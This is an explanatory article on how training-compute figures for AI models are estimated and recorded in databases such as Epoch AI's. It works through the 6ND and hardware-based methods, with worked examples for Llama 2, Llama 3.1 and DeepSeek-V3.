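# How training compute databases are compiled from technical reports

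## What a training compute database records

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers use it to compare the scale of training runs because models trained with more compute generally perform better. The EU AI Act also ties some of its reporting requirements to it. Developers rarely publish the figure, so compilers of public databases work it out from details that developers do publish, such as the size of the model or the number of chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains what it calls the largest of these databases, which covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 onwards.

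Other publications rely heavily on the database. Our World in Data charts its figures for general readers in *Notable AI models*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses it for counts of notable models and for compute trends. Epoch AI lists the UK government among those who cite its research.

### Units and terms

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is different from FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the rate at which a chip performs these operations. The Nvidia A100, on which Meta trained its language model Llama 2, has a peak of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilization is the share of the peak used for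 the model's own training arithmetic.

Technical reports often use other units. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (the usual kind of training chip) running for one hour. It means little without the name of the chip, since newer chips do far more in an hour than older ones. A petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP (a 1 followed by 20 zeros). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, whereas chip makers and Epoch AI count it as two. A compiler who copies a figure counted the first way without doubling it enters half the right number.

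A language model's training compute depends mainly on its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the number of tokens it processes, which are units of text, often parts of words. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This calculation applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For sparse (mixture-of-experts) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, compilers count only those active parameters.

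Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining is the long main run on a large body of general text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on smaller, selected data and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces those that score well. The training compute field in Epoch AI's database is meant to combine the compute from pretraining and fine-tuning. Under the conventions in Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, it also includes the compute used to train any earlier model that the developer built on. The compilers don't adjust for number format, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. For some old models, they count integer operations instead of floating-point operations.

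### The record for Llama 2-70B

Epoch AI's *Records* page explains the database's fields using the entry for Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. The table below lists the fields related to compute. Its last column shows how many of the 3,731 models in the database had each field filled in on 27 November 2026.

| Field | Entry for Llama 2-70B | Models with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,429 (38%) |
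| Estimation method | Hardware, Operation counting | 1,449 (39%) |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 2,377 (64%) |
| Training hardware | Nvidia A100 SXM4 80 GB | 1,199 (32%) |
| Hardware quantity | 1,000 chips | 860 (23%) |
| Training time | 1,728 hours | 558 (15%) |
| Utilization (MFU) | 0.4191975017 | 63 (2%) |
| Confidence | Confident | 3,535 (95%) |
| Notes | Free text with the working | 1,690 (45%) |

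The notes are the most useful part of the record for anyone who wants to check it. For Llama 2-70B, they contain two calculations. One starts from the 1,720,320 GPU-hours that Meta reported and assumes a utilization of 0.40, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The other is the product of parameters and tokens above, 8.4 × 10²³. The recorded figure, 8.1 × 10²³, lies between them, and the compilers do not explain in the notes how they arrived at it. Either an ordinary average or a geometric mean (the square root of the product) would round to this figure.

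The note for DNABERT, a model of DNA sequences, is more explicit. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* calculates 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP from "about 25 days on 8 NVIDIA 2080Ti GPUs" and an assumed 30% utilization. A separate count of operations gives 8.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The note uses the geometric mean of the two estimates, 1.07 × 10²⁰, which the database shows as 1.1 × 10²⁰. A user who sees only the database figure cannot tell that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.7.

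Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual last revised in 2024, asked contributors to record each calculation and the sources of its inputs, and to link to a separate notebook when a calculation had more than about five terms. Reviewers checked that a value looked plausible compared with those of similar models but were not expected to redo all the work, which makes the notes more important.

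Some fields depend on others in ways the column names don't show. For example, the A100s used to train Llama 2-70B would have performed 1.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 1,720,320 GPU-hours at their full 312 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the recorded compute value, 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, by that total gives the recorded utilization to all ten digits. Someone evidently calculated the utilization from the compute value, so using it in the hardware method to confirm that value would be circular.

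For fine-tuned models, the compute value includes the base model's training, but the training time field does not. Compute estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the training hours therefore covers only the fine-tuning.

The confidence field's three main levels range from accuracy within a factor of 3 to accuracy within a factor of about 30. A single label covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and describes whichever recorded value is least certain. Since 95% of models have a label but only 38% have a compute value, many labels cannot describe compute. Some labels are placeholders such as "Unknown" or "Unverified". The downloadable file has more columns, which DataHub, the host of a copy, lists as including chip-hours, post-training compute, and lower and upper bounds on training compute.

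### Where the compute value comes from

The estimation-method field has five options: "Reported", "Operation counting", "Hardware", "Cost" and "Benchmarks". A record can list more than one. If the developer states a compute figure, the compilers enter it directly. Otherwise, they prefer operation counting, which calculates compute from the model's size and training data. Their next choice is the hardware method, which multiplies the number of chips, training time, peak FLOP/s per chip and utilization. Epoch AI ranks it lower because developers often don't report utilization, so the compilers have to assume a value, typically 30–50% for a large run. When a developer publishes too little for any of these methods, the compilers may compare the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests) with those of models whose compute they know.

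Epoch AI used each method of obtaining a compute value in its mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The value for Inflection-2 comes from its developer's announcement, the one for Llama 3.1-405B from parameters and data, the one for GPT-4 from chips and training duration, and the one for Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores. Cost has no fixed place in the order of methods. For Mistral Large, the compilers divided a known training cost by a cloud provider's rental price to get chip time.

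Users can also filter records by the method field. Anyone studying how benchmark scores rise with compute should exclude compute values that the compilers inferred from benchmark scores, because those values already assume a relationship between the two and the results would partly reflect that assumption. Our World in Data uses the field to color its chart by whether the developer reported the compute, and it counts a model as reported if "Reported" is among the listed methods.

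### Which models are in the database

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page sets minimal requirements for entry: reliable documentation, a component that learns, and a training run. The database excludes designs that nobody trained, however influential. Where a developer released several versions of a model, the compilers favor the one with the most compute.

Epoch AI finds models through literature reviews, company announcements, news coverage and benchmark leaderboards, and runs a weekly automated web search for new releases. It aims to add major models within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months.

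The search for very large models has been more systematic. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, checked the top model on every Papers With Code benchmark with more than 100 submitted results. They also went through models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran keyword searches in 15 languages other than English. They found many models that were new to them in Chinese-language results on Baidu. Their methods could not find models that companies trained but never announced, and they had no estimate of how many exist.

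Within the database, Epoch AI marks three overlapping subsets, and its own pages disagree about two of them.

**Large-scale** models are those whose training compute exceeds a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use the same figure as an indicative criterion for a general-purpose AI model, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The database also flags 521 models as *possibly* over the threshold.

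There are 1,128 **notable** models. A model qualifies if it meets any one of several criteria: a state-of-the-art result, more than a million monthly users, historical significance, a high training cost or many citations. Staff can also mark a model as notable at their discretion. "Many citations" means over 5,000 on the Inclusion page, but over 1,000 on the Epoch AI page where users explore and download the data. The 2024 guide also used 1,000, which suggests that 5,000 is the newer rule. The cost threshold on the Inclusion page is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater, while on the data page it is simply $1 million.

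**Frontier** models are those near the top by training compute on the day of release. The Records page, which counts 138 of them, sets the cutoff at the top 5. The data page and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) overview set it at the top 10, although another copy of the data page from Epoch AI has the top 5. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says staff "clarified" the criterion in May 2025 but gives no number. Anyone whose result depends on the cutoff can avoid the frontier flag by sorting the models by release date and compute and applying a stated cutoff.

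### What the gaps mean

A model with an empty compute cell may still be large. In 2024 Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and listed another 86 that might exceed it, including Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, but for which they had too little information to tell. Similarly, 8 of the 33 models on the list of those above 10²⁵ FLOP have no figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI attributes only one of the other 25 values, for Inflection-2, directly to a figure that the developer stated. A user who filters the compute column for models above a threshold will therefore miss those without a value, and the values that remain will mostly be estimates.

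The gaps are also systematic. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. As a result, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, though actual counts have probably grown more. Compute values have kept rising because outsiders can estimate them without the developer's help. For recent years, the parameter and compute columns therefore describe different sets of models, and dividing one by the other would be misleading.

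The structured fields alone are often not enough to check a value independently. At least 948 models have a parameter count but no compute value, because operations can't be counted from model size without the amount of training data. At least 871 compute values have no training time listed with them. Utilization is recorded even less often, with 63 entries in the whole database, and some of those may not be measurements, as the Llama 2-70B entry shows. Most hardware estimates therefore rely on a utilization that the compiler chose, and any recorded reason for that choice is in the notes.

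Some gaps in the database are filled later. Epoch AI's *Database updates* page explains that staff may add a model before its compute estimate, so the newest entries are less complete than they will eventually be. Staff also keep adding older models. Stanford HAI therefore warns that its yearly counts may differ from those in its previous edition, and it gives the date of its snapshot, 12 February 2026. Anyone else who publishes a number from the database also needs to give the snapshot date.

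Coverage also varies by period and field. In June 2026 the database held 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010. The compilers drew these older models mainly from textbooks and reviews. Models trained with little compute are less likely to be notable or publicly documented, so Epoch AI expects projections from its data to undercount the models above a compute threshold once that threshold is far below the frontier.

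## Llama 2 and Llama 3.1: counting operations and counting GPU-hours

Meta published the size, amount of training data and GPU-hours for its Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 language models, so anyone can estimate their training compute by both operation counting and the hardware method. The two estimates differ by less than 10% for Llama 2-70B, but by almost a factor of three for the smallest Llama 3.1 model.

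### Where 6ND comes from

Database compilers usually calculate the number of operations used to train a dense model as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Most of a language model's parameters are weights in large matrices. To process a token, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. With these two operations per weight, the forward pass, which calculates the model's output, takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters.

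Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights to reduce the error in the output. At each layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The preceding layer needs the second result for its own calculation. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, and the two passes together take about 6N.

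Multiplying by the number of tokens gives 6ND. Repeated passes through the data count too, so Epoch AI's formula includes the number of epochs (complete passes through the dataset) as a separate factor. A compiler has to check whether the reported token count already includes these repeats. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports training on 2 trillion tokens, with the most factual sources repeated more often. That total already includes the repeats, so it goes into the formula unchanged.

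The formula 6ND leaves out the weight update, which takes only a few operations per parameter and happens once per batch. Llama 2's batches held 4 million tokens, so the chips did about 24 million operations per parameter between updates. The update matters more with very small batches, for which Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute puts the ratio of backward to forward operations at up to 3:1 instead of 2:1. The guide's appendices on recurrent networks and dropout use 2.5:1, which would turn 6ND into 7ND.

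For an early project on compute trends, Marius Hobbhahn tried to measure this ratio directly. He ran 13 image-recognition networks on a Tesla P100, an older GPU, using profilers, programs that count operations while a model runs. Most of the profilers could count only the forward pass. The one that covered both passes missed some operations and counted others repeatedly, in one case 16 times. After he deleted the duplicates, the ratio was close to 2:1. Utilization was mostly between 30% and 75%, except for two types of network at about 4% or less, where he suspected more miscounting. His utilization figures also depend on two assumptions, one about counting conventions and one about number format. Each would change the result by a factor of two on its own, but the two effects happen to cancel.

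These measurements are weak evidence about language models trained on thousands of chips. They did show that profilers were unreliable, and Epoch AI's guide advises using profilers with caution.

### The hardware formula and utilization

The hardware method uses this formula:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

GPU-hours already combine the number of GPUs and the training time, and only need to be multiplied by 3,600 to convert hours to seconds. Peak FLOP/s depends on the number format. For the H100, the successor to the A100, NVIDIA lists 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format, so using the wrong figure makes the estimate off by a factor of two.

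Utilization has two common definitions. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chip does about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes the repeated work, while model FLOP utilization (MFU) doesn't. A run with full recomputation and an HFU of 40% has an MFU of 30%. Using the HFU to estimate that run's training compute from GPU-hours would overstate it by a third.

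*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a formula with the same problem, taken from Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. It gives training time as 8TP/nX, where T is tokens, P is parameters, n is the number of GPUs and X is the FLOP/s that each GPU achieves. The 8 includes a repeated forward pass, so X is a hardware rate that counts the repeated work. Multiplying X by the number of GPUs and the training time therefore gives 8TP, not 6TP. Epoch AI's 2024 manual had a single utilization field, defined as achieved over maximum FLOP/s, which doesn't specify whether repeated work counts. Epoch AI now keeps MFU and HFU in separate fields, though only 25 models have an HFU entry.

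When a developer reports no utilization, compilers estimate it from earlier runs. Epoch AI's guide lists 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard, 43–52% for a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that aimed to maximize it, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. The guide suggests 30% for large language models, the bottom of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI now calls typical. If the true value lies in that range, assuming 40% makes the compute estimate at most a third too high or a fifth too low.

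### Llama 2-70B

For Llama 2-70B, 6ND gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware estimate in the compilers' notes, written out in full, is:

1,720,320 A100-hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The compilers' note omits the factor of 3,600, although their result includes it. The expression as written gives 2.1 × 10²⁰.

The 40% utilization is the only assumed input in the GPU-hour estimate. At full speed the A100s would have performed 1.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the operation count implies a utilization of 43.5%. This difference in utilization accounts for the entire gap between the two estimates. The utilization in the record can't be used to decide between them, because it was calculated from the recorded compute value.

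Under Epoch AI's order of preference, 8.4 × 10²³ would have been a better entry than the recorded 8.1 × 10²³. The recorded value is 4% lower, a negligible difference given that its label allows an error of a factor of three.

Meta's total of 1,720,320 GPU-hours equals exactly 1,024 GPUs running for 70 days, or 2,048 GPUs for 35 days. Its figures for the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters equal exactly 7.5 and 15 days on 1,024 GPUs. Numbers this round suggest that Meta multiplied the size of the cluster by its days of use instead of adding up the time each chip spent computing. If so, the hours include idle time, and the implied utilization of 43.5% is lower than the utilization during training. The database lists 1,000 chips and 1,728 hours, or 72 days. Their product is within 0.5% of Meta's total, but both fields could be far off if Meta used 2,048 GPUs.

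### What 6ND leaves out

The largest omission is attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in its context (the text the model processes at once). In every layer, the chip compares the current token with each token in the context, then combines information from them according to the results. These operations multiply numbers computed from the tokens by each other instead of by weights, so a count based on parameters misses them.

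Their cost depends on the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token. Comparing takes 2 × width × context length operations per token and layer, and combining takes the same again. The formulas for Llama 3 in *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run language models, contain both products. That makes 4 × width × context length for the forward pass, and three times as much with the backward pass:

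attention FLOP per token ≈ 12 × layers × width × context length

Llama 2-70B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 4,096 tokens. Attention adds 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token to the 4.2 × 10¹¹ from 6N, or 7.7%, which would raise the total from 8.4 × 10²³ to 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that each token attends to the whole context. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so causal masking limits each token to earlier ones, which on average make up half the context. Software that skips the other half does half the attention arithmetic, for a total of about 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

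The table shows the same calculation for the Llama 3.1 models, using the dimensions in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Context (tokens) | Attention as a share of 6N, full context | With the masked half skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 4,096 | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8,192 | 27% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 8,192 | 15% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 8,192 | 8% | 4% |
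| Llama 3.1-405B | 131,072 | 134% | 67% |

This omission causes a larger relative error for small models, because parameter counts fall faster than attention compute as models shrink. In the 405B model, attention on the full context takes as much compute as everything else at a context length of about 98,000 tokens. Meta therefore kept long sequences for the end of training, when it used about 800 billion tokens to extend the context in six stages from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Even if all those tokens had come in sequences of the maximum length, attention with masking would have added only about 3% to the compute for the whole run. Meta also blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence, which further reduces the necessary arithmetic. For a model trained on long sequences throughout, 6ND could miss a large part of the compute.

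Embeddings cause an error in the other direction. A model turns each input token into numbers by looking up one row of a table. The table's entries are parameters, but the lookup needs no arithmetic, so 6ND overestimates the number of operations. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the table holds 6.5% of the parameters of the 8B model and 0.5% of those of the 405B model.

Epoch AI counts the operations in the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design later language models follow, layer by layer and gets 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for the forward pass. Training takes three times the compute of the forward pass, so the total for 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens is 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Applying 6ND to all 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

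Most of this gap comes from an error in the example, not from the embedding tables. The example uses 64 as the input size of the attention layers, but the model represents each token with 1,024 numbers. With 1,024, the same formulas give 9.3 × 10¹⁸, 3% below 6ND. The error is hard to spot because the example's parameter count still matches the published 213 million. They match by coincidence, because the example also overcounts parameters elsewhere, which offsets the undercount in the attention layers. It counts two embedding tables and an output layer separately, whereas the model uses one shared matrix for all three. The output layer multiplies by this matrix, so 6ND correctly includes it.

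For image networks, the parameter count can be a very poor guide to the number of operations, because a convolutional network slides small filters across an image and reuses the same weights at every position. In an example from Epoch AI's guide, a layer has 16 filters with 125 weights each and applies them at 40,000 positions. The 2,000 weights therefore take 160 million operations per image in the forward pass, where 2N would give 4,000. The guide therefore recommends counting connections instead of parameters. However, its own total for the layer, 1.0 × 10¹² operations, is 6,400 times too high because the calculation squares the height and width of the image instead of the size of the filter. The guide's table has the correct formula, but the table in the newer Epoch AI page has the incorrect one. No record depends directly on the example, since its network is imaginary, but a contributor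 who copied the formula from the newer page would get a badly wrong result.

### Llama 3.1-405B

Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took almost fifty times as much compute to train as Llama 2-70B. Counting its operations requires the number of training tokens, on which sources differ. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, which reproduces Meta's model card, gives only "15T+", meaning more than 15 trillion. *the llama 3 herd of models*, aniketmi's summary of Meta's technical report, gives 15.6 trillion. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, gives 16.55 trillion, but in Meta's report that is the number of tokens a planning calculation suggested for a model with 402 billion parameters.

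For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula gives 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's report gives the same figure for its training budget. The agreement is good evidence that the inputs are right, but it is not much of a test of the formula, since Meta very likely used 6ND as well. If Meta had included attention on the full context, its figure would have been about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

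For the hardware method, the model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, as does the copy in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. Notebookcheck attributes 39.3 million hours to the 405B model, but that is the total for all three Llama 3.1 models. Using that total with an assumed utilization of 40% would give 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly 50% too high. The correct hours give 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilization.

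At full speed, 30.84 million H100-hours would amount to 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The operation count is 34.5% of that, but Meta reports higher MFUs of 43% with 8,192 GPUs, 41% with 16,384 GPUs, and 38% with the longest sequences. Two differences in what the figures measure could explain the gap.

MFU normally includes attention operations, which 6ND leaves out. The largest model of Meta's first Llama generation had 65 billion parameters and processed 380 tokens per second on each A100, which is an MFU of 47.5% if only 6N FLOP are counted per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* calculates 49.46%, which is exactly the result of adding attention with the formula above for a context of 2,048 tokens. For Llama 3.1-405B, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than 6N per token gives. If Meta counted in the same way, its MFU of 41% corresponds to about 38% in 6ND terms.

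Downtime could explain the rest. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during one 54-day period, most of them from hardware faults, but says useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the GPU-hours include the lost time, and the loss was near 10%, 38% utilization drops to about 34%.

That is very close to the 34.5% from the GPU-hours, though the evidence may not justify so close a match. Meta does not say whether its hours include downtime. The model card defines them as the total GPU time "required for training each model", which might include fine-tuning, since Meta also ran that on its production infrastructure. Recomputation is an unlikely cause, because Meta trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens without it.

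The two methods agree more closely for the 405B model than for the other Llama models. The table below compares 6ND with the reported GPU-hours for each model, using 15 trillion tokens for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models.

| Model | GPU-hours | 6ND (FLOP) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 184,320 (A100) | 8.4 × 10²² | 41% |
| Llama 2-13B | 368,640 (A100) | 1.6 × 10²³ | 38% |
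| Llama 2-34B | 1,038,336 (A100) | 4.1 × 10²³ | 35% |
| Llama 2-70B | 1,720,320 (A100) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.46 million (H100) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 14% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.0 million (H100) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 30.84 million (H100) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% |

All four Llama 2 models have utilization within the typical range. The 34B model has the lowest, and Touvron and colleagues list it with a power limit of 350 watts per GPU instead of 400, which may have slowed it down. The smaller Llama 3.1 models are well below the range. Assuming 40% utilization would overestimate the compute of the 70B model by a factor of 1.6 and that of the 8B model by a factor of 2.9, which is about the largest error the "Confident" label permits. Including attention in full at 8,192 tokens raises the 8B model's utilization only from 14% to 18%, so attention is not enough to explain the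 low figure. Meta gives no explanation on the model card.

### Choosing between the methods

These results support Epoch AI's preference for operation counting. When the developer reports parameters and tokens, 6ND is likely to be within about 10% of the actual training compute for a large dense model with a moderate context length. Attention can make the error somewhat larger for small models such as Llama 3.1-8B. The hardware method depends on utilization, which varies by a factor of three even among models from one developer. Epoch AI once compared the two methods on a few models where both were possible and found differences of up to a factor of 1.7, but the difference for Llama 3.1-8B is larger.

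Data for the hardware method are also scarce. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) examined 897 models from Epoch AI's data and found both a training duration and a chip count for only 131, or 15%. For another 103, the researchers reversed the formula to infer GPU-hours from the recorded compute and chip type. This is reasonable for estimating energy use, but the inferred hours can't be used to confirm the compute value they came from.

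Reported GPU-hours may cover more than the final model. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open model with 65 billion parameters, attributes 165.9 tonnes of carbon emissions to pretraining, 4.2 to fine-tuning and 49.8 to loss spikes. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's error, after which developers typically return to an earlier saved version and repeat part of the training. Because the emissions are proportional to energy use and each GPU drew roughly constant power, the spikes must have used about 30% as much GPU time as pretraining. A compute estimate based on all the GPU-hours would include that work, but one based on 6ND with the final token count would not.

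*LLaMA* (2023) estimates that Meta used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop its first Llama models, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours. The final run of the largest model took about 21 days on the same number of chips, or about 1 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI counts pretraining and fine-tuning of the final model but not trial runs, so the project total would be several times too high for its database, even after subtracting the GPU-hours used to train the smaller Llama models.

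The hardware method is the better choice when the developer has not disclosed the number of tokens, or when the architecture makes operations too complicated to count. It can also be better when the developer reports both the chip-hours of the final run and a measured MFU. The estimate then requires no assumptions, and it includes attention operations if the MFU does. This is an advantage for models with long contexts or several training stages, where 6ND is least accurate.

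Most developers report only some of these details. For Llama 4, its 2025 generation, Meta again published H100-hours, reporting 5.0 million for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of notes by outside researchers, divides the approximate token counts by these hours and gets 8–9 million tokens per GPU-hour for both models. The notes present this only as a rough check, because utilization changes between training phases and training on images adds computation that the token counts don't reflect. Both models are also sparse, so an operation count has to use their active parameters.

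## DeepSeek-V3: active parameters in a sparse model

DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give its size as 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters as N, 6ND gives:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

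Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times the estimate from active parameters and far outside the factor of three that Epoch AI's "Confident" label allows. DeepSeek also published its GPU-hours, so the estimate can be checked with the hardware method. This is harder than for the Llama models because DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic.

### How a token passes through the experts

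The two main parts of each layer in a language model are attention and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers have 256 routed experts and one shared expert, which processes every token. The model represents each token as 7,168 numbers, which the router multiplies by a small matrix of weights to get a score for each routed expert. The router then sends the token to eight experts with high scores, within a limit on how many machines those experts can be spread across. The layer adds the outputs of these eight, weighted by their scores, to the output of the shared expert.

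The other 248 experts do no arithmetic for that token. They don't affect the model's prediction, so the backward pass doesn't use the token to change their weights. The six operations per parameter therefore apply only to the parameters the token passed through. Other tokens in the batch go to other experts, so the chips still have to store and update all 671 billion parameters.

Adding up the compute used by each expert gives the same total. On average, a routed expert receives 8/256 of the tokens, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion. An uneven distribution of tokens doesn't change the total, because every token still goes to eight routed experts.

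### What "active" includes

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the parameters of DeepSeek-V3 layer by layer. The parameters used in the arithmetic for one token add up to 36.6 billion.

| Part of the model | Parameters used per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight routed experts in each of 58 layers | 20.4 billion | 56% |
| One shared expert in each of 58 layers | 2.6 billion | 7% |
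| Attention weights in all 61 layers | 11.4 billion | 31% |
| Feed-forward blocks in the first three layers, which have no experts | 1.2 billion | 3% |
| Output layer | 0.9 billion | 3% |
| Routers | 0.1 billion | 0.3% |

Leaving out the shared experts would lower the 6ND estimate by 7%, and counting only the routed experts would lower it by 44%. A compiler could make a similar error when a developer publishes the number of experts but no active parameter count. For DeepSeek-V3, multiplying the 671 billion total parameters by 8/256, the fraction of routed experts each token uses, gives 21 billion. This is 43% below the stated 37 billion, mainly because every token uses all the attention weights.

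The input embedding is a smaller source of confusion. It holds 0.9 billion parameters but, as in the Llama models, needs no arithmetic. One version of DeepSeek's notes on the model's Hugging Face files gives 36.6 billion active parameters including the output layer, while another gives 36.7 billion including both the output layer and the input embedding. These figures should differ by 0.9 billion, so at least one is wrong. The layer-by-layer sum with the embedding is 37.6 billion, which suggests that someone swapped two digits in 36.7. For 6ND, 36.6 billion is the better value, though the rounded 37 billion is only 1% higher.

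DeepSeek-V3 also has an extra prediction module, which learns to predict one token further ahead during training. It adds 11.5 billion parameters to the 671 billion. In the version of the notes that leaves out the embedding, the module has 1.5 billion active parameters, including a second use of the output layer. Users can run the model without this module, so a parameter count for the finished model may omit it, but training it still used compute. Including it adds 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4%.

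### DeepSeek's own count per token

Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13% more than the 6ND approximation gives.

Attention accounts for the difference. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, units that compare tokens in parallel. Each head compares vectors of 192 numbers and combines vectors of 128. These dimensions give the same 187 million attention weights per layer as *Memory Analysis*, so they are very likely right. Comparing and combining the vectors takes 31 billion operations per token if the masked half of the context is skipped. Adding this to 220 billion, which is six times 36.6 billion, gives close to 250 billion. That figure therefore excludes the extra prediction module. Including the module would bring the total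 for the run to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The attention formula used above for the Llama models would have left out most of this. It applies when the heads together are as wide as the model, but in DeepSeek-V3 they are almost three times as wide. With the model's width of 7,168, the formula gives only 11 billion operations per token.

The same table in Zhao and colleagues' paper is less convincing for dense models. It gives 394 billion operations per token for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, but 6N alone is 432 billion, and attention can only increase that. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is more credible because its components sum to the total.

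### Number formats and peak speed

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed in the formats that matter here. DeepSeek reports about 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining, which is 54 days on that cluster. Dividing the operation count by the chip time gives the average speed of each chip:

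3.286 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.66 million hours × 3,600 seconds) = 343 trillion FLOP/s

Whether this speed is normal depends on the number format. It is 35% of the BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, almost the same share as for Llama 3.1-405B. In FP8, a faster but less precise 8-bit format, the peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and the speed is only 17% of that.

If DeepSeek had published the GPU-hours but not the number of tokens, a database compiler would have had to estimate compute by choosing a peak throughput and assuming a utilization rate. The table shows the possible estimates.

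| Peak used | 30% utilization | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

Treating DeepSeek-V3 as an FP8 run and assuming the usual 30–50% utilization would overestimate its compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9. Under Epoch AI's guidance, the estimate would be labeled "Confident" because utilization was the only assumption, and that label would technically be correct, though only barely at the high end of the range.

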